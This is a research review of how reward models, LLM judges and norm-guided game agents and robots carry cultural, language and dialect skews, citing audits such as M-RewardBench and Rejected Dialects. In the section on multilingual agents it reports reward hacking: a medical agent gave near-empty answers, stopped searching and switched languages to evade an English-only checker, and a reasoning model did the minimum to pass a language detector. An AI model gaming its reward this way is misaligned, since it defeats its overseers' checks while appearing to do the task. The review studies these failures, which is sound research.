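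These experiments show that reward models inherit values from their base models, but not that the values are Western. Gemma, from an American company, leaned towards communion compared with Llama, as did the Chinese model Qwen, so agency and communion cannot simply be equated with Western individualism and the closer social ties of other societies. The researchers did not compare the models' scores with the answers of people from different societies, so the results cannot show which society any of the models resembles.

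The method would also miss a skew that Llama and Gemma share, because it detects only values on which base models differ. Ghate and colleagues found such a shared skew, a secular lean, in all six of their models. It could come from text that all the base models learned from, or from the preference pairs that developers used afterwards.

### Who labels the preference pairs

Preference pairs can introduce a skew if the people who label them are unrepresentative, and outsiders often cannot check who those people are. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI described the labellers for an influential 2022 model as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, but that most later datasets of human preferences came without such information. Some reward models have no human labellers. Starling, for example, learned from rankings by GPT-4, so its American-looking opinions about countries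 cannot have come directly from human labellers.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared their own dataset, Community Alignment, with two other public datasets, PRISM and an early one from Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
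| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with a sample balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US, UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |

In Anthropic's dataset, each labeller made an average of almost 1,500 comparisons, so a few people's habits could strongly influence the data. Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit a broader group for PRISM by setting up separate studies in 33 countries, so that Europeans and North Americans, who dominate the recruitment website, would not crowd out everyone else. They still describe their sample as skewed towards white, Western and educated people, and all participants had to speak English.

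The PRISM participants talked to chatbots about subjects of their choice and rated the replies of up to four models at a time, from a total of 21. The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences are due to chance, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot from sample to sample.

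Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew small samples of participants, found each sample's favourite model, and checked how the rest of the population had rated it. In the American data, models chosen only by men tended to suit other people less well than models chosen by a representative sample. Models chosen by 100 white participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than models chosen by a representative sample of 100, but left non-white participants worse off.

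No choice of labellers would have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time among Americans who saw it alongside others. A single reward model can't satisfy everyone either.

### Options that labellers never see

A perfectly representative group of labellers can still produce skewed data if the responses they compare are too similar. Labellers can only choose among the responses in the dataset, which are usually written by a language model.

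Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For most requests, the researchers prepared one reply at each end of a value axis and a balanced one between them, and added a standard reply from Llama.

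In all five countries, people's preferences centred on the balanced replies but varied widely, with many people in each quarter of the values map. When 21 language models wrote their own replies to the same requests in English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's preferences fell within the region the models covered. The models' lean therefore fits many Americans poorly, as well as people elsewhere, which is another reason not to call it simply American.

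When a model wrote four replies to the same request, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average, so someone who wanted one usually could not choose it. The set included a reply that expressed survival values 30% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether training could work with such data. They replaced the human labellers with a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one kind of value, such as traditional ones, and trained models on its choices. With ordinary sets of replies to the PRISM prompts, the trained models barely differed from the originals, even when the replies came from 21 different models. Consistent labels could not teach a model traditional values, because the replies in each set hardly differed in how traditional they were.

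A small change to the prompt largely solved the problem. The researchers asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values". A traditional reply then appeared in 60% of the sets and a survival reply in 53%. When models trained on these sets competed with the originals, the judge preferred the trained models' replies about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with about half before. The same judge labelled the data and graded the results, so the results show that the models learned to match the judge's labels for traditional values, which may differ from those that people who hold these values would give.

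The same problem could affect the greeting robot. If every recording shows it either shaking hands or saying hello, labellers in Kyoto can say which of the two they prefer, but not that they would rather see a bow. When the robot eventually tries a bow, the reward model will still score it, but without labels for bows, the score will depend largely on what the base model learned about them from its training text.

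## Audits of reward models: languages and dialects

A reward model that scores a robot's greetings may treat the same greeting differently in different languages. It may be worse at distinguishing good greetings from bad ones in some languages, or it may give identical content a higher score in one language than in another. These two faults affect an agent differently, and researchers need different tests to find them.

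### Ranking errors and shifted scores

Suppose a robot greets some guests in English and others in Hindi. A good greeting deserves 1 point and a poor one 0. The reward model ranks the greetings correctly within each language, but adds 2 points to every Hindi greeting.

| Greeting | Score in English | Score in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 3 |
| Poor | 0 | 2 |

The good greeting scores one point higher than the poor one in both languages. If training only compares greetings to the same guest in the same language, the extra 2 points for Hindi cancel, as they do in the Bradley–Terry formula. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, makes this kind of comparison. The policy responds to one prompt several times, and GRPO compares each response's score with the group's average. With one good and one poor greeting, the average is 0.5 in English and 2.5 in Hindi,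 so the good greeting is half a point above average in both languages.

The shift matters when training compares scores across languages. One method keeps every episode that scores above a fixed threshold and trains the policy to imitate those episodes. With a threshold of 1.5, it keeps every Hindi greeting and discards every English one, regardless of quality. Methods that subtract one overall average from every score are less vulnerable. The shift makes their updates noisier, but over many episodes it does not favour good or poor greetings within either language.

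A robot that can choose its language also gets more reward by greeting everyone in Hindi, because even a poor greeting in Hindi scores higher than a good one in English.

Researchers usually test reward models by their ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. The model in this example would score 100% in both languages, so the test would not reveal the problem.

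### Ranking accuracy outside English

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately 25 models rank responses in 23 languages other than English. They used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 prompts from an English benchmark, each with a better and a worse response, then had people check the translations and remove unsuitable items. Prompted judges were on average 3% less accurate than in English. Trained reward models were more than 8% less accurate, and the worst lost over 13%.

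Some models were much more consistent across languages than others. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, scored between 82% and 85% in every language. One reward model based on Llama 3.1 scored 80% in Spanish but only 64% in Hebrew, where guessing would score 50%. Among the ten best models, the average drop was 2.3 points for reasoning problems and 6.2 points for ordinary chat, which is closer to judging a greeting.

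Part of the drop comes from the translations, since the models did better on better translations. The tested models are also old. *mR3* (2025) still described reward models as worse outside English, but *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models outperform the ones Gureja and colleagues tested.

More recent studies of prompted judges have found similar gaps. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between right and wrong answers to exam questions in 15 languages. The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of available text does not fully explain this, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more text. The gaps were also larger for the humanities and social sciences than for maths and engineering,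 so judgements about social life may suffer more than judgements about facts that are the same everywhere.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) runs such tests without human labels by damaging a good answer, for example by cutting off the end or shuffling the sentences, so that the original is always the better of the two. A small version of Qwen chose the original 84% of the time in Hindi, 82% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice on 52% of the Swahili pairs and 37% of the English ones. The test used only ten original answers per language, so Hindi's small lead over English means little. Larger judges may do better in Swahili.

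A judge can also reach different verdicts on the same comparison in different languages. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, gave four judges 419 pairs of answers in English and in Chinese. All four were 3 to 6 points more accurate in English, and translating the pairs into Chinese changed 11% to 14% of the verdicts. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, report much weaker agreement for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On one reasoning test the judges were right 83% and 85% of the time, but their agreement across languages was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures are hard to reconcile, because about half the answers in the test were correct, and with judges this accurate, agreement should exceed 0.4 even if their errors in different languages were unrelated.

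#### Answers in two different languages

The studies disagree about whether judges favour English when two answers are in different languages. Yin had four judges compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They rated the two as tied 82% to 98% of the time, and when they chose one, all four picked the Chinese version more often. But Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that most of their judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, some still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question.

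The difference may come from the tasks. In Yin's study, the answers were equally good and the judges could declare a tie. In the other study, one answer was right and one was wrong, so the judges had to identify the right one. A judge that cannot tell whether a Swahili answer is correct may default to the English one.

#### Judges that nobody has checked

Developers often use language models as judges in languages where nobody has compared their judgments with people's. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed a large archive of research on language technology. Of 650 papers that mentioned language models as judges, only 33 used them on several languages or on low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Researchers compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language in 23 of the 33, but sometimes only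 in an easy one. One team built a judge for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. None of the papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

None of these accuracy tests would detect a shift in scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* by giving four reward models and four prompted judges the same responses from M-RewardBench in 23 languages, including English. English scored near the bottom, so the models did not simply favour it.

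| Language | Average score from judges (1 to 5) | Average score from reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The reward models gave English the lowest average score of all 23 languages. They tended to score languages higher the smaller their share of the web (a rank correlation of −0.81). The link was weaker for the prompted judges, but two additional judges, GPT-4.1-mini and a version of Qwen3, also gave their highest scores to languages such as Hindi and Hebrew.

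Differences in scores between languages can be large even when ranking accuracy is high. One reward model from Skywork correctly ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But under a single threshold intended to pass half of all responses, 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. A reply that accepted this premise scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. Higher scores can let bad responses through, so they do not mean that a model serves speakers of a language better.

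#### Possible causes

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that a model is less certain what good text looks like in an unfamiliar language, and so applies a looser standard. To test this, they measured each response's total surprisal, which is higher when the base model gives the text a lower probability. Languages with higher surprisal received higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Other measures of uncertainty showed the same pattern, including how much a judge's verdicts varied when the researchers repeated a question.

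Uncertainty does not fully explain the differences in scores between languages. Within a single language, more surprising chat responses mostly received lower scores, and a response's language still helped to predict its score after controlling for surprise. Surprise per token was almost the same in every language, so total surprise mostly reflects the number of tokens a model needs to represent the text. Ghate and colleagues found that most of their models preferred longer replies, and a similar preference could produce some of the correlation between total surprise and score.

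A more serious complication is that the researchers scored only the worse response in each pair, because these scores varied more. A model that is better at recognising bad answers in English would score them lower in English, even if it gave no general bonus to other languages. English scores were furthest below those in other languages on safety questions and difficult chat questions, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

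The two explanations have different consequences for training. A uniform bonus cancels when training compares responses to the same prompt in the same language. If the model instead gives good and bad answers more similar scores in Hindi, training in Hindi is weaker, as if the optimisation pressure were lower. Both may be happening. Subtracting each language's average score closed 61% of the gap in how many responses passed the threshold, so much of the gap behaves like a uniform shift, but the remaining 39% does not.

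This correction also requires software that can identify the language, which is difficult when people mix languages. A standard tool labelled 44% of prompts as English when they contained Hindi text inside an English frame.

The translations could also have affected the scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues say they were done by professional human translators, but Gureja and colleagues, who built the benchmark, say they used Google Translate and had people check the output.

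Earlier studies conflict on the direction of the bias. The review of judges for low-resource languages cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to score too high when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in Latin script. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several other studies in which judges gave such languages lower scores. Models therefore don't consistently favor either English or other languages.

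### African American Language

Dialects allow a closer comparison than languages do, because two versions of a sentence can share most of their words. Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested how 17 reward models handle it.

They used software to convert 1,843 prompts and pairs of responses from the English benchmark that Gureja and colleagues had translated into African American Language. The software changes grammar and spelling by fixed rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models ranked the converted responses less accurately than the originals. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN.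 A reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but preferred a reply that gave a PIN when the question lacked the possessive "'s" and the verb "is".

The researchers also compared the scores of each response in the two dialects. All the models scored the mainstream versions higher, with medium to large effects (Cohen's d of 0.44 to 1.03). But this could partly be a penalty for awkward text, since speakers had rated the naturalness of some of the software's output at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test was also limited, because the tweets had no prompts and did not resemble a chatbot's replies.

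A third comparison is the most relevant to training. When the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in the user's dialect. The models also scored mainstream replies higher when the prompt was in mainstream English. A policy trained on these rewards would therefore learn to answer everyone in mainstream English.

The reward models favour mainstream English without any information about what a particular user wants, though some users might prefer it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

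#### When the bias changes direction

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found a much less consistent bias in ten newer reward models. The test used reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, with the same correct answer attached to both versions. Eight of the ten models gave significantly different average scores to the two versions, but every model favoured standard English on some tasks and African American English on others. Across all the models, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and higher for the dialect on logic and planning problems, with no significant difference on maths. All the effects were small, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.25.

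Yang also repeated a test by Christian and colleagues in which reward models score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Words that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than words that appeared only in the standard texts, such as "calculate" and "regardless". These words differ in meaning and tone as well as dialect, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would score the standard and dialect versions of the same sentence.

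The two studies changed different parts of the conversation, which may explain much of the disagreement. Yang's main test changed only the question, whereas Mire and colleagues changed only the answer in the comparison that showed steering towards mainstream English. A reward model could consistently penalise dialect in answers while responding unpredictably to dialect in questions.

The effects on training would also differ. A question's dialect changes the score of a given answer, but if it changes the scores of all possible answers equally, the change cancels when those answers are compared. A penalty for answers in dialect does not cancel, because the policy can avoid it by answering in mainstream English.

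This explanation is incomplete. Mire and colleagues also found lower ranking accuracy when both the question and the answers were in dialect, and Yang did not test whether the models could tell right answers from wrong ones. The studies used different models and kinds of text, so only a test of both designs on the same models could show how much each difference matters.

### Agents that work in several languages

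Agents that use tools generally do worse outside English. *BabelArena* (2026) tested five leading models on 699 tasks in 23 languages. In lower-resource languages, a larger share of the failures came from using tools wrongly or losing control of the sequence of steps. The agents also needed up to twice as many input tokens, and they often switched to English when a task required structured output. *LoWAgent* (2026) found that web-browsing agents did worse in every low-resource language it tested than in English, and usually did worst in Amharic.

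The best agents lose less performance outside English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), Claude 4.7 Opus scored 75.6 in English and an average of 73.0 in other languages on tasks that required it to adapt to changes. Outside English, every agent scored lowest on ambiguous requests. These studies tested finished agents, so they do not show whether rewards caused the gaps.

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a reward can change the language an agent uses. The researchers used GRPO to train an agent that searches medical documents and answers patients' questions. Part of the reward came from a language model that checked whether the documents supported the answer. With the strictest checker, the agent first learned to give very short answers that contained little to check. When the researchers blocked this, it stopped searching.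 After a further fix, it began to answer in languages other than English, which the checker's English-only prompt could not handle. GRPO did not prevent this, because the competing answers to one question could be in different languages.

Two other studies describe similar behaviour in models that produce text. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), models being trained to translate into Chinese often produced non-Chinese text because part of the reward did not penalise it. A large penalty for other languages solved the problem. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), a model had to reason in a particular language and earned rewards from a judge and a language detector. It learned to reason partly in English and Chinese, using just enough of the required language to pass the detector.

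In all three cases the reward had an obvious gap. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that a policy could exploit ordinary differences in score in the same way, but they did not train one. The formula for the trained policy shows roughly how strong the effect could be. If a base model answers an English-speaking guest in Hindi once in a million times, and Hindi answers score one point higher, Hindi becomes as likely as English when β reaches about 14. Slocum and colleagues describe a range of 10 to 100 as typical. But a real policy has to produce Hindi answers during training before training can reinforce them, and at those odds it may never produce one.

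This obstacle does not apply to the preference for mainstream English, because a chatbot that already answers in mainstream English will receive the higher reward from the start. Training would mostly strengthen that existing tendency. Mire and colleagues did not train a policy either, so it is unknown how strong the tendency would become.

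## Game agents and robots guided by models of social norms

Audits can show that a reward is skewed, but not how an agent would act on it. Since about 2020, researchers have built game-playing agents and robots that choose their actions with help from a model of proper behaviour. These models were trained on sources as different as a comic strip and more than a million moral judgements. The agents show how such a model changes behaviour and what drawbacks it can have, but it is less clear whose standards they follow.

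### A children's comic as a source of norms

An early project took its norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Each strip shows Gallant behaving properly and Goofus behaving improperly in the same everyday situation, so each sentence can be labelled by which character it describes. For *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They trained language models on half of the sentences to tell proper behaviour from improper.

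The best model classified 91% of the remaining sentences correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task matched the comic's labels only 82% of the time, so the model may have learned some standards particular to the comic.

It did worse on other stories. Without further training, the best accuracy was 74% on events from a 1928 book of plots and 73% on science-fiction summaries. The paper's other statistics imply that about three-quarters of the plot events had the same label, so always giving that label would have done as well as the 74%. Crowdworkers in the United States labeled the plots. The researchers first removed overtly racist or misogynistic plots, which left only 900 of the original 1,462, so norms can evidently change a lot over time as well as between societies.

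Frazier and colleagues describe the comic's norms as "Western (specifically American)". Two years later, much the same team used the classifier to guide agents in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021). They also describe Gallant's conduct as that of "an exemplary child in western society" at the time of the comics.

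### Combining manners with a task reward

The classifier reads a description of an action and outputs two numbers. N⁺ is higher the more the action resembles Gallant's behaviour, and N⁻ is higher the more it resembles Goofus's. Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of using these numbers. The simplest multiplied the task reward by N⁺:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} \times N^{+}$$

Another multiplied it by the difference between the two:

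$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} \times (N^{+} - N^{-})$$

This formula can turn a task reward into a penalty when the classifier rates an action poorly. Suppose ending a bank robbery earns 1 task point. Persuading the robbers to surrender, with an N⁺ of 2 and an N⁻ of −1, would earn 3 points. Shooting them, with the opposite values, would earn −3.

The remaining method, re-ranking, left the reward alone and changed the agent's choice at each step. A policy network gives each available action a a score, ℓ(a), and actions with higher scores are more probable. Re-ranking multiplies that score by the same difference:

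$$\ell'(a) = \ell(a) \times (N^{+} - N^{-})$$

For example, a post-office clerk whose scores are 2 for stamping a form and 1 for helping a customer will stamp the form 73% of the time. If the classifier's difference is 0.5 for stamping and 1.5 for helping, multiplying gives new scores of 1 and 1.5, and the clerk helps the customer 62% of the time. If an action's original score is negative, multiplying it by a large approval makes the action less likely instead of more likely.

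### Three game worlds

The researchers tested the agents in three small text games, in which the agent picks each action from a list. For comparison, they trained an agent on the task reward alone.

In Playground World, the agent plays a child who has to put on sports gear, attend a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help or interrupt its teammates, neither of which affects the task reward. All the agents learned to earn the full reward. Normative actions made up about 40% of the actions taken by the re-ranking agent and by the agent that used N⁺ alone, while the comparison agent learned to complete the task without them. But the paper defines normative actions in this game broadly, as any that the task doesn't require and that don't make it fail. That would include interrupting a teammate as well as helping one.

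In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than doing the informant a favour and talking the robbers into surrendering. The comparison agent favoured violence because it was quicker. Both agents with modified rewards learned to take the peaceful route almost every time, which is direct evidence that a language model's judgement of social norms can change what an agent learns. The re-ranking agent preferred the peaceful route less consistently.

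In Clerk World, the agent looks for forms in a post office and stamps them. Each time it helps a customer or colleague, one form stops earning a reward. The agents with modified rewards almost never helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the reward for good manners was too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler explanation, based on their formulas, is that helping earns no task reward, and zero multiplied by any approval score is still zero. The re-ranking agent helped far more often, but earned only about 40% of the highest task score.

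The comic teaches that helping people is good, but not how many forms a clerk should leave unstamped to help someone. That trade-off depended on the scale of the classifier's output, which the researchers could have raised or lowered. People in different societies may well disagree about how long a clerk should keep a queue waiting to help one customer, and the comic doesn't cover this even for American norms.

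#### The effect of rewording

The classifier classifies descriptions of actions, so its output depends on the wording. The researchers had 50 crowdworkers describe the actions to avoid choosing the words themselves, and used three descriptions of each action. The table shows the classifier's average confidence that some of the actions were proper or improper.

| Action | Proper | Improper |
|---|---|---|
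| Help teammates | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Make fun of others | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Beat informant | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Go south | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The classifier barely distinguished helping teammates from annoying them, and it rated walking south as worse than shooting robbers. The researchers trained an agent in Superhero World on each of the three sets of descriptions separately. The agent strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets, but it mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third because the classifier had misjudged some of the descriptions.

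These errors limit what the project can show about culture. Americans would also reject a ranking that puts shooting people above walking south, so if this agent behaved badly in another country, American norms might not be the cause. Al Nahian and colleagues say that designers could substitute a classifier trained on another society's norms, but note that suitable texts are uncommon. They also built their game worlds around Western ideals, so testing a different classifier would require different games.

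### GALAD and Delphi

Later work replaced the comic with a much larger collection of judgements. The language model Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, for example that killing a bear is wrong. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used Delphi to guide an agent called GALAD through 25 text adventure games. Games like these can reward bad behaviour. In *Zork 1*, for example, a player gains points by breaking into someone's house.

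Delphi did not supply GALAD's reward. Consulting such a large model at every step would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers used it in advance to train a much smaller model that suggests actions. The smaller model learned from records of other games, and each recorded action counted for less if Delphi gave it a high probability of being bad:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad})\big) \times L$$

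Here L is the usual penalty for failing to predict the recorded action, and λ is a fixed scale. An action with a 90% probability of being bad has a tenth of the influence of one with a 0% probability. During play, the smaller model suggests some actions, and the agent learns which of them earn the most game points.

This method can introduce a skew in the same way a base model's habits can. If Delphi rated a harmless local custom as wrong, the smaller model would rarely suggest it. The agent would then have few chances to learn that people welcome the custom, even if its reward were fair.

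The table compares GALAD with other agents. The harm score comes from labels that other researchers had attached to actions in the games.

| Agent | Average harm score | Share of game points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agent without a moral model | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Earlier agent with a different moral model | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same earlier agent with more training data | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
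| GALAD with an added penalty in the reward | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD with Delphi's judgements reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% |
| GALAD with guidance from the games' harm labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% and improved task performance by 4%. The 25% is the reduction in harm relative to progress in the game, from 0.44 for the next best agent to 0.33 for GALAD. Harm itself fell by about 15%. The 4% is the relative improvement from 3.62% to 3.76% of the available points, so even the best agent did not get far in the games.

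Adding a penalty for bad behaviour to the reward made GALAD more harmful and less successful. The researchers suggest that balancing two goals makes training noisier. The penalty came from a smaller version of Delphi, and that model's errors may also have contributed. Unlike the potential-based shaping described earlier, a direct penalty can change which policy is best.

#### Disagreement about harm

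The researchers checked the harm labels by having five crowdworkers judge each of 210 scenes from the games. The workers considered 81% of the scenes morally relevant. They agreed with the original labels about whether an action was good or bad 67% of the time, but agreed about all the details, including whom it affected and how serious it was, only 24% of the time. Two workers judging the same scene agreed on whether the action was good or bad 83% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect.

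Some of this disagreement may come from differences in context rather than values. The original labels treat breaking into a house as wrong regardless of what happened before, whereas the crowdworkers could see the previous 15 turns of the game. Because agreement on the details was poor, Ammanabrolu and colleagues scored the agents only on whether their actions were good or bad.

They also acknowledge that Delphi's training data, the games and the harm labels all lean heavily towards Western norms. The guidance and the grading share a source, since the lead author of the harm labels also led the work on one of the five datasets behind Delphi. An agent could do better on this test by moving closer to Western judgements, and the harm score would not show any offence this caused elsewhere. Harm was lowest when the games' own labels guided the agent, as expected, since the same labels were used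 to measure harm.

### A robot that passes people in corridors

A robot that shares a corridor with people needs manners as well as the ability to avoid collisions. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, used a vision-language model to guide a small wheeled robot. The robot did not learn from the model's judgements. Instead, planning software compared possible movements and chose the one with the lowest cost:

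$$C = w_g\,C_{\text{goal}} + w_o\,C_{\text{obstacle}} + w_s\,C_{\text{social}}$$

One cost rises when the robot moves away from its goal, another when it risks a collision, and the third when it behaves impolitely. The weights w set their relative importance.

To calculate the social cost, the system first waits until a detector notices a person, a gesture or a door. It then sends GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, a camera image together with the robot's current movement and some rules of etiquette. The model replies with a direction (left, right or straight) and a change of speed. Software turns the reply into a recommended speed v_h and turning rate ω_h, and compares every possible movement with them:

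$$C_{\text{social}} = a\,|v - v_h| + b\,|\omega - \omega_h|$$

Suppose the robot is moving straight ahead at 0.28 metres per second, and the model's reply translates to 0.18 metres per second and a turning rate of −0.5, where negative means right. If a and b are both 1, continuing straight at the same speed has a social cost of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, while following the advice has a social cost of 0. The planner can still reject the advice if following it would lead to a collision.

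Song and colleagues tested the robot in four indoor situations, with 21 runs in each. Its average success rate was 27 percentage points higher than that of the same planner without the social cost, and its collision rate was 19 points lower. Most of the gain in success came from a situation where a person gestured for the robot to stop. The ordinary planner failed there every time because it relied on a laser sensor that could not interpret gestures. Seven participants in each situation rated the robot's behaviour, with average scores of 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.4 to 4.0 for the ordinary planner.

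#### Keeping right

One rule in the prompt was "Move to the right when passing by a person." Song and colleagues compare this to driving rules in North America. They suggest rewording it for countries where people keep left, but do not report trying this.

The wrong rule could do practical harm. A robot and a person approaching each other pass easily if both keep right or both keep left, but if the robot keeps right and the person keeps left, they end up on the same side of the corridor. A robot without a rule would sometimes pick the correct side by chance, so in a country where people keep left, the American rule could be worse than none.

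This skew is easy to correct because the designer can see the rule and edit it. A convention that comes from the model itself is harder to notice. GPT-4V's explanation for its advice on one image was that people generally keep to the right, although that may have come from the prompt.

#### Personal space

In their survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) warn that personal space, passing preferences and polite behaviour vary between cultures. The survey's general formula for robot navigation uses a single minimum distance between the robot and any person. If a person is standing in the middle of a corridor two metres wide, a robot with a minimum distance of 1.2 metres has to wait, while a small robot with a minimum of 0.6 metres can squeeze past. Depending on the culture, people might find the first robot uselessly timid or the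 second one rude.

Learning from human demonstrations does not necessarily solve this problem. Cai and colleagues point out that SCAND, a large collection of journeys by robots under human control, comes from a single city and may reflect local habits. Song and colleagues trained a robot on SCAND for comparison, and it performed worse than the other two. But it often failed to return to its path after avoiding someone, so this result is little evidence of whether its social behavior was too local.

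Because norms are often ambiguous, Cai and colleagues recommend that robots represent their uncertainty about them instead of always assuming that one action is correct. A robot that is unsure which side to pass a person on could slow down and see where the person goes.

### Norms that nobody states

A designer can write a rule about corridors into a prompt, but a household robot will meet many situations that its designers did not foresee. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice the relevant norm by themselves. They created 550 simulated scenes covering 11 everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, waiting in a queue and returning a shared object. In every scene, the instructions mentioned only the goal, which the agent could reach with or without breaking a norm.

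GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned the actions from a first-person view. Without guidance, they reached the goal in 67% of trials but followed the norm in 25%.

| Guidance in the prompt | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad reminder, such as "traffic rules" | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The models never followed the norms about washing used dishes and returning shared objects unless the prompt stated them. With the norms in the prompt, compliance was 43% and 50% of trials, respectively. Stating the norm against entering private rooms raised compliance from 1% to 71%.

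The researchers found that, without guidance, the models' most common error was failing to work out that a norm applied. When the prompt stated the rule, this error became much less common, but the models more often gave up the goal to follow the norm or broke the norm to reach the goal. These failures do not look like the influence of another society's norms. An agent can therefore behave badly even if its human prior contains the right norm.

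General knowledge of norms helped little. Giving Gemini 3 Pro five entries from a database of 150,000 norms raised its compliance from 22% to 25%. Describing the relevant people and objects in the scene, without mentioning any norm, raised it to 67%. Ghate and colleagues similarly found that judges did best when the prompt contained only the relevant facts about a user. A robot may therefore gain little from a large database of local customs if it can't tell which custom applies.

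#### An American answer key

Retrieving examples from similar situations worked better in an earlier study. In *EGONORMIA*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed models first-person videos and asked them to choose the most appropriate next action and the reason for it. GPT-4o chose both correctly 40% of the time. Five examples from similar situations raised this to 49%, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41%, so relevance mattered here too.

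The best model in the study scored 54%, compared with 92% for people. But all the annotators who helped decide the correct answers were from the United States. People elsewhere might score lower because their norms differ, not because they understand norms less well. The examples that improved GPT-4o's score also came from these annotators, so a robot that used them would rely on American judgements. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that norms vary between cultures and advise users to check the data for bias.

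### Tests against another society's norms

None of these studies tested its agents against the norms of a second society. The table shows where each agent's guidance came from and how the researchers judged its behaviour.

| Agent | Source of guidance | Standard for judging behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the three game worlds | American comic | Researchers' labels in Western-style games |
| GALAD | Delphi | Harm labels with a Western lean |
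| Corridor robot | GPT-4V and written rules | Success, collisions and participants' ratings |
| Planners in simulated scenes | Language models' own expectations | Researchers' rules for each task |

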